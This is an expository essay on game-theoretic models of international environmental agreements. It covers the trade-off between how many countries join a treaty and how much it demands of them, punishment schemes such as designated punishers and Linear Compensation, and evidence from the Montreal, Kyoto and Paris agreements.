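In the three-country case, each country normally shows 90 percent of full restraint and gets a payoff of 4.5. After a violation, the violator does penance by going up to 100 percent while the other two drop to 75 percent. Each punisher then gets 3 × 2.5 − 4 × 0.75 = 4.5, the same as it would get by forgiving, so the punishers have no reason to cancel the penance. The violator gets 3.5 during its penance and would get 4.5 by refusing, but refusing delays its return to the treaty by another period.

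At the cap, *p* always equals *b*/*c*, which is 75 percent here. As the number of countries grows, the treaty's depth falls towards the same figure. With ten countries, the punishers drop only from 78 to 75 percent, and with 200 the drop is barely measurable. The punishment still deters because so many countries make this small drop together.

At the cap, the violator is only just willing to do its penance, so any impatience lowers the cap slightly. With three countries and δ = 0.9, the cap falls from 4.5 to about 4.4.

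The depth is much lower when restraint costs a country far more than it gets back from its own effort. With *b* = 1, *c* = 20 and 100 countries, full restraint would give each country a net gain of 80. The cap is 99/20 = 4.95, or about 6 percent of that gain, so the treaty can demand only about 6 percent of full restraint.

All 100 countries would prefer the 80 from full restraint to 4.95, and they could sign a treaty requiring it. But the treaty would not last, because the countries would renegotiate its punishments away. Barrett acknowledges that his approach somewhat weakens the usual standard of rationality. In his earlier work, members always took the greatest joint payoff available to them, but here they accept a lower one so that every country can belong. Weak renegotiation-proofness allows this because it only requires comparing points within a single plan.

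Barrett's derivation also assumes that every other member takes part in the punishment. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) rejects the trade-off between depth and breadth when countries are patient enough.

### When breadth is worth the loss of depth

When there are too many countries for all of them to sustain full restraint together, they can either leave restraint to a small group or sign a consensus treaty. Barrett writes that they will often do better with the consensus treaty, and the formulas show when. The example below assumes 100 countries with *b* = 1 and a narrow treaty with as many members as can sustain full restraint. Total restraint is in units of one country's full restraint.

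| Cost *c* | Members of the narrow treaty | Total restraint, narrow | Depth of the consensus treaty | Total restraint, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 2 | 2 | 75% | 75 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 51% | 51 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 11% | 11 |
| 20 | 21 | 21 | 6% | 6 |
| 50 | 51 | 51 | 4% | 4 |

In the top row, which has the same ratio of cost to benefit as the running example, the broad treaty achieves nearly forty times as much as the narrow one. At a cost of 20, the narrow treaty achieves more than three times as much as the broad one. Ignoring rounding, the broad treaty produces more restraint when the number of countries is greater than both 1 + *c*/*b* and (*c*/*b*)². Because costs are linear, more total restraint also means a larger total payoff.

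At a cost of 20, the narrow treaty gives each of its 21 members 21 − 20 = 1 and each outsider 21, while the broad consensus treaty gives every country 4.95. A country that expects to be among the 21 therefore prefers the consensus treaty, even though it does less for the world, and a country that expects to stay out prefers the narrow one. In this model, members of a narrow treaty never do better than they would under the consensus treaty. This may help explain why governments would choose a broad, shallow treaty even where a narrow one would achieve more.

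### Do treaties achieve least where most is at stake?

In 1994, Barrett used both a participation game and a repeated game with renegotiation to conclude that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. He also made the stronger claim that cooperation is hardest to sustain where it is needed most. The limit of 1 + *c*/*b* implies this for full restraint.

Barrett found a similar pattern in a model of rich countries paying poor ones to conserve biological diversity, also in the FAO report. Two parameters describe how steeply the benefit of further conservation falls and how steeply its cost rises. When they are 100 and 10, full cooperation among twenty donors would raise their total payoff by 1,823, but no more than three donors could sustain cooperation. When they are 100 and 0.01, as many as 71 donors could sustain cooperation, but full cooperation among twenty would raise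 their total payoff by only 0.02. He infers that a treaty with very many signatories is unlikely to require much that they would not have done anyway.

High stakes make a treaty harder to sustain only if the benefits of restraint rise faster than its costs, because the limits depend on the ratio of cost to benefit. If *b* and *c* both rise a hundredfold, the gain from cooperation does too, but the number of countries that can sustain it stays the same. In the biodiversity model, the limit is seven donors whether full cooperation would add 1.2 or 124.

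The consensus treaty does not fit Barrett's claim well either. With 100 countries and *b* = 1, full restraint is worth about 99 to each country when *c* is 4/3, and the treaty secures 75 percent of that gain. When *c* is 50, full restraint is worth 50 and the treaty secures 4 percent. The share rises again as *c* approaches 99, where full restraint is worth 1 to each country and all 100 can sustain it. The treaty does worst in the middle of the range, when *c*/*b* is about half the number of countries. Barrett's claim is about how many countries can sustain full restraint, and it does not carry over to treaties whose depth can vary.

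### What changes when countries are unequal

These models assume that all countries are alike and that none pays another to join. If countries are unequal, those with the most to gain are the natural members, which settles the question of who joins. But inequality can also make several treaties possible instead of one, and the members then have to agree on how to divide the work.

Two unequal countries can fail to reach a deep agreement even if both would keep their word. Suppose *a* is 1, each unit of B's restraint is worth 6 to A, and each unit of A's restraint is worth 1 to B. Their combined payoff is greatest if B provides 6 units and A provides 1. A would then get 36 − 0.5 = 35.5, but B would get 1 − 18 = −17, so B would refuse. If A pays B between 17 and 35.5, both gain. Without a payment, they would have to settle for a shallower agreement, such as one unit each, which is worth 5.5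 to A and 0.5 to B.

With many countries, inequality has mixed effects. Harstad reports that it often makes the stable coalition smaller, and that a large coalition may require transfers when countries are very unequal, although one study found that transfers can increase emissions. Grabisch and colleagues describe work by Yulia Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw in which unequal countries form large, stable treaties without transfers. But these treaties have to include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution. Such countries contribute little, so the treaty grows without reducing emissions much.

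Inequality also creates a more familiar reason for shallow treaties, which is that the least willing member limits the depth. Suppose that *b* is 3, *a* is 1, and ten eager countries would each provide 20 units of restraint, while others would provide no more than 10. By themselves, the eager countries get 9 × 3 × 20 − 200 = 340 each. If every member must provide the same amount, admitting reluctant countries halves the depth to 10, and the eager countries gain only if at least five reluctant ones join. If the treaty lets each group provide what it is willing to, every reluctant country that joins adds 30 to each eager country's payoff, and no country has to do less.

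Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the trade-off follows from the assumption that all members must set their policies at the same level, and that for a broad class of problems it disappears when they can set different levels. This is a good answer to the worry that reluctant members will dilute a treaty, but a weaker answer to Barrett's model, in which countries are identical and have no use for different levels.

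## Do better-designed punishments remove the trade-off?

Treaties in Barrett's model are shallow because every other member punishes a violator, and when there are too many punishers, they would all rather forgive. *A climate agreement with full participation* (Froyn and Hovi, 2008) changes this one feature by letting only a few designated punishers suspend their restraint after a violation.

### One punisher among 200 countries

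During the violator's penance, which lasts one period, the designated punishers suspend their restraint and every other member carries on as before. Then full cooperation resumes. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, one punisher is enough for 200 countries:

| | The violator | The punisher | Each of the other 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the violation | 596 | 596 | 596 |
| Period of the violation | 597 | 593 | 593 |
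| Period of penance | 593 | 597 | 593 |
| Every period afterwards | 596 | 596 | 596 |

A country that violates the agreement gains 1 at once and loses 3 in the next period, so it complies if δ is at least 1/3. If it refuses its penance, it gets 594 instead of 593, but it must do the penance a period later and again loses 3. The other 198 countries face the same choice, because any of them that stops restraining without permission becomes the next violator. The punisher gets 597 by punishing and 596 by restraining, so it punishes.

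Everyone except the punisher would gain by returning immediately to full restraint. The punisher would get 596 instead of 597, so it would refuse, and its refusal is enough to make the agreement weakly renegotiation-proof. With two punishers the agreement would lose this property, because each would get only 594 by punishing and both would prefer to forgive.

Fujita and Takashima derive the general condition. If *k* is the number of designated punishers and countries are very patient, the agreement holds when

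(*c* − *b*)/*b* < *k* ≤ *c*/*b*.

There must be enough punishers that a violator loses more than it gained, but few enough that the punishers don't prefer to forgive. These two bounds are exactly 1 apart, so exactly one number of punishers always works. Neither bound depends on the number of countries, so full restraint is possible however many there are.

With 100 countries, *b* = 1 and *c* = 20, the consensus treaty reaches only about 6 percent of full restraint. Twenty designated punishers could sustain full restraint, which is worth 80 to each country, compared with 4.95 under the consensus treaty.

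### How patient the countries have to be

Using fewer punishers also weakens the deterrent. A violator loses the restraint of only *k* countries, so it complies only if δ is at least (*c* − *b*)/(*kb*). Under Getting-Even, 200 countries in the running example need a δ of only 1/597, because 199 of them punish. With designated punishers and *b* = 3, the requirement depends on *c*:

| Cost *c* | Punishers | Lowest δ |
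|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5.9 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.95 |

The patience required changes in jumps because the number of punishers must be whole. At a cost of 5.9, two punishers would prefer to forgive, so one punisher alone has to deter a violation that gains 2.9 with a punishment that takes away 3. At a cost of 6, a second punisher becomes credible, and much less patience is needed. Kratzsch, Sieg and Stegemann, in *An international agreement with full participation*, found a similar jump in a model where greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere. They also found that treaties are easier to reach for gases that stay there longer.

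In these examples, each country either restrains itself or does not. Asheim and Holtsmark let countries choose any level of emissions, and proved that if δ is high enough, a treaty is still weakly renegotiation-proof when no alternative would be better for every country.

A simple version in the model with variable depth shows how high δ must be. Suppose that *k* punishers drop all their restraint for one period while the violator and everyone else stay at *x*. A violation saves (*a*/2)*x*² and costs the violator *kbx* a period later, so it does not pay if

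*x* ≤ 2δ*bk*/*a*.

A punisher also saves (*a*/2)*x*², but it loses the restraint of the other *k* − 1 punishers. It does not prefer to forgive if

*k* ≤ 1 + *ax*/(2*b*).

A deeper treaty needs more punishers to deter cheating, and because restraint costs more in a deeper treaty, more of them are willing to punish. With *a* and *b* equal to 1, the best depth for 200 countries is 199 units each. The two conditions together allow:

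| δ | Punishers | Greatest depth | Share of the best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 38 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 99% |

At δ = 0.9, a treaty of 19 countries can reach its best depth of 18 units. A treaty of 200 can also require 18 units, but its best depth is much greater. Impatience therefore keeps a large treaty far below its best depth, but it does not make each member do less than it would in a small treaty. More elaborate punishments might do better than this simple version.

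The relevant δ is measured over the time between a violation and the response to it. Fujita and Takashima point out that the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period lasted five years, and that its accounting rules would reveal a violation no earlier than two or three years after the period ended. A government with a δ of 0.97 a year has a δ of about 0.8 over seven or eight years. In the example above, that delay would cut the greatest depth from 32 percent of the best to 4 percent.

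### Splitting the world into regions

Having more than one treaty similarly limits the number of punishers. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) compares a single global treaty with two regional ones. If a country in region A cheats, only the other members in region A suspend their restraint. They benefit from region B's restraint whether they punish or forgive, so that benefit does not affect their choice. Each treaty can therefore have up to 1 + *c*/*b* members, the same limit as a single global treaty.

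With *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, that means two treaties of two members each, so four countries restrain themselves instead of two. Fujita and Takashima note that the two treaties cannot differ in size. Four countries are still a small part of the world, but the same arithmetic works with more than two regions. A hundred treaties of two countries each could cover 200 countries, and each country's partner would in effect be its designated punisher.

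### Making the violator do more

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, keep the total amount of restraint the same during a punishment and change only who provides it. Under their rule, which they call Linear Compensation, each country starts with a target. Its obligation in the next period is

target + α × (its own shortfall − the average shortfall),

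where α is a number fixed in advance. Suppose that three countries each have a target of 10, that α is 1.5, and that one of them provides only 7. Its shortfall is 3 and the average is 1, so next period it owes 13 and the other two owe 8.5 each. The total is still 30. If all three meet these obligations, they return to 10 each.

Heitzig and colleagues set the total at the level that gives the countries the greatest combined payoff. Any alternative plan that makes one country better off therefore makes another worse off, so the agreement passes the strong test of renegotiation-proofness as well as the weak one. When all countries benefit equally, an α of at least 1/δ is enough to deter cheating by one country or by a group acting together.

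The Kyoto Protocol had half of this rule. It added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its next obligation, but it did not reduce what the others owed. The total cuts required would then have been more than the countries wanted. This gave them all a reason to waive the penalty, so a country that never met its obligations would have gone unpunished.

Linear Compensation works only if the violator can do more than its target and the others can do much less. If the violator in the example keeps providing 7, its obligation rises by 3 each period and the others' obligations fall by 1.5. By the eighth period the others' obligations are negative, which means emitting more than they would have without an agreement. Heitzig and colleagues accept that if there are limits to what countries can emit and lose, deterrence depends on δ and on the particular costs and benefits. In the yes-or-no model the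 rule cannot support full restraint, because a country already at full restraint cannot restrain itself further.

They also assume that an extra unit of restraint costs the same in every country, as it would with an efficient market in emission permits. Otherwise, shifting restraint to the violator could raise the total cost and give everyone a reason to shift it back. If the countries misjudge the best total, only the weak test is sure to be met. The countries also still have to agree on the targets.

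### Can more members make a treaty deeper?

The grim threat reverses the trade-off because the greatest depth members can sustain, 2δ*b*(*m* − 1)/*a*, rises with membership. With *a* and *b* equal to 1 and δ = 0.25, three members can sustain 1 unit each, ten can sustain 4.5, and 200 can sustain 99.5. Harstad writes that a treaty can be "deep because it is broad". A temporary breakdown can also work. At δ = 0.9, a single-period breakdown sustains about 95 percent of the best depth, whatever the number of members.

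This formula is the same as the one for designated punishers, except that *m* − 1 countries punish instead of *k*. More punishers deter deeper violations, so a larger membership would support a deeper treaty if everyone were sure to carry out the threat. But everyone would rather forgive. Even if the violator does penance, the other members are all willing to punish at the best depth only if the treaty has at most three members. The participation game has the same limit, but for a different reason.

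### Making it costly to leave

Other models produce large treaties by changing what happens when a country leaves. Harstad describes his 2016 work with Marco Battaglini, in which countries limit their emissions by treaty but decide for themselves how much to invest in green technology. A country that has invested a lot can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more in the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest little when a treaty is about to expire.

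If one country stays out, the others may sign a treaty for only one period, hoping it will join the next one. Investment then falls, which hurts the absent country too. The prospect of this loss can be enough to keep a country from staying out. By Harstad's formulas, with δ = 0.9, a treaty can have up to 21 members if green technology and using less energy are equally costly in the model, but only four if technology is twice as costly.

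The result also depends on timing. Harstad reports that when Eichner and Kollenbach changed the order of decisions in 2023 so that short treaties no longer discouraged investment, the coalition became small again. But Kováč and Schmidt got large coalitions without any investment problem by assuming that the remaining members could not sign a one-period agreement. In Colombo and colleagues' model, where countries can join or leave at any time, broad, shallow treaties end sooner than narrow, deep ones but leave every country better off.

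The fear that one departure will set off others made treaties of five and eight members stable in the linear model, and it also makes treaties of 13 and 20 stable. *Self-enforcing climate coalitions for farsighted countries* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2022) applies the idea to a model of the world economy and climate in which countries differ in wealth, productivity and fuel reserves. If governments are patient, the possible treaty sizes are 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, 81, 149 and so on, where each number from 7 onward is the sum of the three before it. Two hundred countries could therefore form treaties of 149, 44 and 7, but not a single treaty of all 200.

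The result still holds when countries can leave a treaty and renegotiate it later. However, Vosooghi and colleagues assume that members carry out the policies they agree on. Their model therefore counters the prediction that few countries will join, but it doesn't show whether members would punish a country that joined and cheated.

### Could the others pay the punisher to stop?

In the plan with one punisher, 198 countries that did nothing wrong lose 3 each during the penance. If the countries cannot pay one another, they cannot avoid this loss. The punisher could do better only by restraining itself less in later periods, which would leave the others with less in total. No alternative makes everyone better off, so the plan passes even the strong test of renegotiation-proofness.

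The answer changes if countries can pay one another. If the penance were cancelled, the violator and the 198 others would gain a total of 597, and the punisher would lose 1. Any of the 198 would therefore gain by paying the punisher a little over 1 to cancel it, since that country would recover its own 3. The violator would then escape without paying anything, and a country that foresees this has no reason to comply. With only two countries, the violator would have to pay for its own pardon, and that payment might still deter it.

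Barrett had already found that his limit still holds when punishers and bystanders can compensate one another, and the example shows why. If a punishment reduces the countries' combined payoff, they can cancel it and share what they would have lost. Linear Compensation avoids this problem because its punishment keeps the combined payoff at its maximum.

A coalition can also punish its members with fines. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, study a coalition whose members can pay one another and may renegotiate in every period. Members have a reason to make the payments they promised because doing so affects how well they are treated later. A fine is harder to bargain away than a punishment that involves relaxing limits, because cancelling the fine saves one member money that another would have received.

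Countries outside the coalition have no part in the next negotiation, so members would not keep a promise to reward or punish them after it. If renegotiation happens every period, members can get outsiders to do more only by paying them within the period. In Miller and Watson's climate example, outsiders therefore make larger cuts than members but end up with lower payoffs, the reverse of the participation game. A treaty with few members might then still secure restraint from many countries by paying them.

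Countries could also hand over the money before anybody cheats. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies games that end after a known number of periods, in which players build up deposits that keep them cooperating even near the end. In the basic version, all cooperation ends if someone cheats, which in the climate case would mean that no country would cut emissions. In a milder version, some players keep cooperating because they have deposits of their own at stake, and the paper calculates how large a final reward this would require. Deposits remove the difficulty of collecting a fine, but countries must still trust whoever holds the money not to return it after a violation.

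### Choosing the punisher and the plan

The countries also have to decide in advance who will punish. During the penance the punisher gets 597 and the other innocent countries get 593, so each of them would like to be the punisher. If they all punished, the punishment would be the same as in Getting-Even, and they would prefer to forgive. The treaty therefore needs a list of punishers, with a substitute in case the punisher is the one that cheats. Being the punisher does not give a country a reason to hope for violations, because it loses 3 when another country cheats and gains only 1 from the punishment.

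Designating punishers in a treaty may not be enough if someone can propose new terms after a violation. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) examines plans in which one party makes a proposal and the others respond. A threat to veto a fixed proposal may be credible, but if the proposer can rewrite it, the plan must also give the proposer a reason to offer the punishment the plan calls for. The treaty's designers would therefore need to check the incentives of the government that drafts the response as well as those of the government that punishes.

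Even if a plan passes every test, countries may not follow it, because repeated games have many equilibria. Harstad describes two ways economists deal with this. One is to assume that negotiators will find the best self-enforcing plan. Most of the optimistic results depend on this assumption. The other is to assume that countries respond only to present conditions, such as the stock of greenhouse gases, and not to who cheated in the past. This rules out punishment, yet Harstad notes that people in laboratory experiments often behave this way when the game is complex.

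Fujita and Takashima suggest that countries can settle on full participation by talking before the game begins. Grabisch and colleagues are more doubtful that results about infinitely repeated games apply easily to international affairs.

### Which assumptions produce the trade-off

Barrett's limit on depth follows if members can punish only by suspending their own restraint and everyone except the violator has to take part. If a few members can punish on behalf of the rest, patient countries can have a treaty that is both broad and deep. This stops working if the countries can also pay to have the punishment cancelled. The punishment must then transfer work or money without reducing the total, and the violator must have enough of either left to give.

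The limit of three members in the participation game arises instead because a country that leaves expects the others to stay and to reduce their restraint only a little. Large treaties become possible if leaving would cause further departures, or if the remaining members would agree only to a short-lived treaty. In a repeated game, members can also treat staying out as a violation and punish it in the same way, but they would have to be willing to punish a country that had broken no promise.

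## Do real environmental treaties show the trade-off?

The Montreal Protocol is both broad and deep. Every UN member state belongs to it, and global use of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99 percent. The two main treaties on greenhouse gases are closer to what the models predict. The Kyoto Protocol set targets for a minority of countries, and the Paris Agreement covers nearly all countries but lets each choose its own target.

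### Three treaties compared

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | All UN member states | About 190 countries, fewer than 40 with targets | Nearly all countries, but not the United States |
| **Required cuts** | Half of CFC use at first, later a complete phase-out | About 5 percent below 1990 emissions, for industrial countries as a group | Whatever each country pledges |
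| **Penalty for staying out** | No trade with members in the controlled chemicals | None | None |
| **Penalty for violations** | None in the original text, but members hinted at trade restrictions | 1.3 times the shortfall, added to the next target | None |
| **Results** | Use of the chemicals down by about 99 percent | Countries that kept their targets met them as a group | Global emissions higher in 2024 than in 2015 |
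| **Status in 2026** | In force, and now also covers some greenhouse gases | In force, but without targets since 2020 | In force |

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were the main chemicals in the original Montreal Protocol.

Kyoto was narrow in practice. China, India and other developing countries joined without targets, the United States signed but never ratified, and Canada left. Barrett warned in 2000 that the treaty might never take effect, or might not last if it did. It took effect in 2005, but Japan and Russia refused targets for the second round, and no third round followed.

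Yet Kyoto was not especially deep either. Russia, for example, only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and the collapse of the Soviet economy had already cut them by about a third. The models set an upper limit on what a treaty can achieve, and a treaty with weak penalties can fall short of it in both depth and breadth. Kyoto is therefore consistent with the trade-off but only weak evidence for it.

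The Paris Agreement fits the prediction better. A government can pledge whatever it already intended to do, so nearly every government was willing to join. But the United States has left twice, in 2020 and 2026, and changes of government explain these departures better than the models do. In the models, a country leaves because a treaty requires too much of it, whereas the United States had chosen its own target.

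### Why the Montreal Protocol became broad and deep

Part of the explanation is that the problem was unusually easy for rich countries. Barrett thinks they would have banned the chemicals even without a treaty. If *b* = 3 and restraint costs a rich country 2 instead of 4, the country gains 1 from restraint even if no other country joins it, so it does not face a prisoner's dilemma.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, take the same view. They write that most of the emissions cuts came before countries ratified the treaty, and they cite the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who thought the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of a cooperative equilibrium". Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, adds that the large American producers, such as DuPont, quickly developed acceptable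 substitutes, which gave them a reason to lobby for the treaty.

This evidence is mostly about rich countries in the treaty's early years. The 1987 text required them to cut CFCs by only half. In 1990, governments agreed to a complete phase-out, which developing countries had until 2010 to finish. Murdoch and Sandler wrote in 1994, too early to judge most of this. Firms may also have developed substitutes, and governments may have made early cuts, because they expected a treaty.

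Poorer countries had less reason to act alone, so the rich ones set up a fund to pay for their phase-out. Suppose restraint costs a poor country 7 and *b* is still 3. The country needs at least 4 from others to make restraint worthwhile. Ten rich countries would gain 30 between them if it restrained, but each would gain only 3, so none would pay the 4 alone. This is why Barrett argues that the payments moved the cooperation problem instead of solving it, from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

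The treaty also bans trade in the controlled chemicals between members and outsiders. How well this deters a country from staying out depends on how many others have joined. Suppose that there are 200 countries, that *b* is 3 and *c* is 4, and that a trade ban between any two countries costs each of them 0.1. If *m* countries have joined, an outsider loses 0.1*m* by staying out. If it joins, it loses its trade with the remaining 199 − *m* outsiders and also bears the net cost of restraint, which is 1. It therefore gains by joining if

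0.1*m* > 0.1(199 − *m*) + 1,

which is true once there are at least 105 members. With fewer members, it does better outside. This makes joining a coordination game. Gilligan notes that when the treaty took effect in 1989 its members were only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82 percent of world CFC consumption. In terms of trade, the treaty probably started well past the tipping point.

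Trade restrictions usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so outsiders may doubt that members will carry out the threat. Barrett thinks the threat was credible in this case because of leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. Members that had given up making CFCs had an interest in shutting out products from countries that had not. He doubted that the same threat could work in a climate treaty, because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases and calculating the emissions from every traded product would be nearly impossible. The European Union has since tried a narrower version, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, which took effect in January 2026.

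Scholars disagree about which of these measures led so many countries to join the treaty. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, attribute the broad participation to a considerable degree to the payments. Barrett holds that payments alone do little when an agreement has to enforce itself, and that the trade restrictions deterred countries from staying out. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up the fund, although both had known about the restrictions since 1987. This suggests that the restrictions alone were not enough, but it does not show that payments alone would have been.

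### Do states comply because treaties ask little?

The Montreal Protocol also comes up in the dispute over why states keep their treaties. The Chayeses' main evidence is that compliance is generally good even though treaty bodies almost never punish anyone. They attribute most violations to vague wording, governments that lack the means to comply, or social and economic changes beyond governments' control. They propose clearer rules, help for struggling governments, and more openness about what each country is doing.

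Downs and colleagues accept the compliance record but compare states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. States choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

In a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 percent, deeper treaties need more enforcement because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty as the agreed cut gets larger. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

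Their best environmental example is oil pollution from tankers, which the political scientist Ronald Mitchell had studied. Their opponents claimed the same case as support. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Governments then began requiring separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, yet almost every owner complied.

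A missing tank is much easier to detect than a discharge in mid-ocean, which supports the Chayeses' emphasis on openness. But ports could also detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Both changes came at once, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. Still, the case shows that a penalty can be both strong and credible if the punisher loses little by imposing it. A port gives up far less by detaining a ship than a country does by suspending its own restraint.

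Downs and colleagues cite the fisheries agreements of eleven international commissions, which were weakly enforced and poorly followed. Many of the violators were developed countries that could have monitored their fleets if they had wanted to.

Downs reports a broader comparison of 50 multilateral environmental agreements signed by the United States. Ten referred to a specific sanction, a sanctioning procedure, fines or domestic enforcement. Five were too vague to classify, and the other 35 had either no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. He and his colleagues then scored each agreement for depth and strength of enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two.

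The correlation suggests that states add penalties when they want deeper treaties, but it does not show that the penalties made the deeper treaties possible. The measure of depth is also crude, because it is based on how far countries' behaviour changed after they signed, which includes changes that would have happened anyway. Downs and colleagues had made this objection to treating the Montreal Protocol as a success.

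Some deep treaties had no written penalties. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, cut warheads by about 40 percent without an enforcement provision. Downs and colleagues discount the arms agreements of that period because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That explanation is weaker for the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which the two countries signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A better explanation is that treaties between two powers can do without a written penalty because each can threaten to start building again. The punishments in Barrett's models are also of this kind, so counting the penalties in a treaty's text misses them.

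### Different obligations for different members

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time than rich ones, which is the kind of arrangement that Gilligan says removes the trade-off. His evidence is a bargaining model illustrated with historical cases, not a statistical test. In one numerical example, five countries pollute a shared resource. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit each and the fifth, which has more to gain from polluting, emits 2. One of the four proposes a treaty:

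| Emissions | Treaty of all five | Treaty without the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the other three | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| The fifth country | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Admitting the reluctant country leads three of the others to cut more. Its cut makes the treaty worth more to them, so the proposer can ask more of them before they would refuse.

The fifth country would still rather stay out, since its payoff is −0.74 inside the treaty and −0.55 outside it. It joins only because the model requires every invited country to accept, so a refusal delays the treaty for everyone instead of letting one country free ride. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. Kyoto also set different targets for different countries, but when the United States refused to ratify, the others went ahead without it.

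Real treaties often have a weaker form of this requirement, called a minimum participation rule, under which a treaty takes effect only once a certain number of countries have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) argues that these rules help treaties gain ratifications, because states are often unsure whether others will cooperate.

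Such a rule protects early members from restraining themselves alone, but it does not stop later countries from free riding. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, suppose a treaty among 200 countries needs 150 ratifications. If 149 countries have ratified, the next one gets 446 by ratifying and nothing by refusing. If 150 have ratified, the next one gets 449 by joining and 450 by staying out. Requiring all 200 to ratify would remove this incentive to stay out, but it would let any single country block the treaty.

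### Depth and ratification in 211 treaties

Bernauer and colleagues carried out the most direct statistical test. They collected 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. They then read the texts and recorded whether each treaty had certain features, such as numerical targets or financial assistance. Their regression allows for how long each treaty had been open and what it was about. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors:

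| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance to any member | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance to developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |

Treaties with numerical targets had fewer members, as the trade-off predicts. Monitoring and enforcement made no clear difference to membership, although the uncertainty ranges include a loss of a fifth of the members. Treaties about shared or global resources, where free riding should be worst, had about 45 percent fewer ratifications than treaties about domestic ones. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a dilemma between depth and participation, and that governments need not weaken treaties to attract members.

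The result for numerical targets is not very secure. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, the working-paper version of the study, also found a negative effect, but it was small and statistically insignificant.

A bigger problem is that the measures record each feature only as present or absent, so a target that demands almost nothing counts the same as one that demands a great deal. Montreal and Kyoto have identical entries for all fourteen features in the regression. The model predicts 145 ratifications for Montreal and 64 for Kyoto only because Montreal had been open for ten years longer. It cannot distinguish Montreal's ban on trade with outsiders from Kyoto's penalty, which a country could escape by leaving.

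Counting ratifications also overstates how many countries accepted a deep commitment. Kyoto has 109 ratifications in the data and counts as a treaty with numerical targets, but fewer than 40 countries had a target. Most of the others accepted help when they ratified but didn't have to cut emissions, so in the models' terms they were members that showed no restraint.

Low participation does not always reflect free riding. *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, by Spilker and Koubi, examines whether demanding treaty terms and domestic requirements, such as legislative approval, deter ratification. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for industrial countries but none for developing ones. The Kyoto negotiators nevertheless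 agreed on such a treaty.

### Treaties written for the members they expect

But negotiators usually try to write a treaty that the countries they want as members will join. If they succeed, comparing finished treaties will not show the trade-off, even if it is real.

With 100 countries and *b* = 1, for example, Barrett's consensus treaties can require 75 percent of full restraint when *c* is 4/3, but only about 6 percent when *c* is 20. If the treaty with *c* = 20 required full restraint, it could keep no more than 21 members under Barrett's punishments. But if negotiators choose 75 and 6 percent, both treaties will have 100 members. A researcher who compared them would find that the deeper treaty had just as many members, and might wrongly conclude that there is no trade-off.

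In this comparison, deeper treaties could even appear to attract more members. This would happen if countries facing easy problems sign demanding treaties and join in large numbers, while those facing hard problems sign weak ones and many still stay out. The hardest problems may never produce a treaty, and so be missing from the data.

Bernauer and colleagues respond that the number of ratifications ranges from 1 to 180, which would be odd if negotiators always wrote treaties to suit everyone. They also find similar results for rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. These checks show that negotiators do not fully control who joins, but negotiators may still consider who is likely to join when they decide how much to ask. Bernauer and colleagues concede that their study probably underestimates how much specific obligations deter countries, and that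 a dilemma may exist while governments are still bargaining.

The same problem affects the estimate for assistance. Negotiators are most likely to offer money when they need developing countries to join, so some of the 648 percent may reflect how much they wanted a broad treaty and how hard they worked for one.

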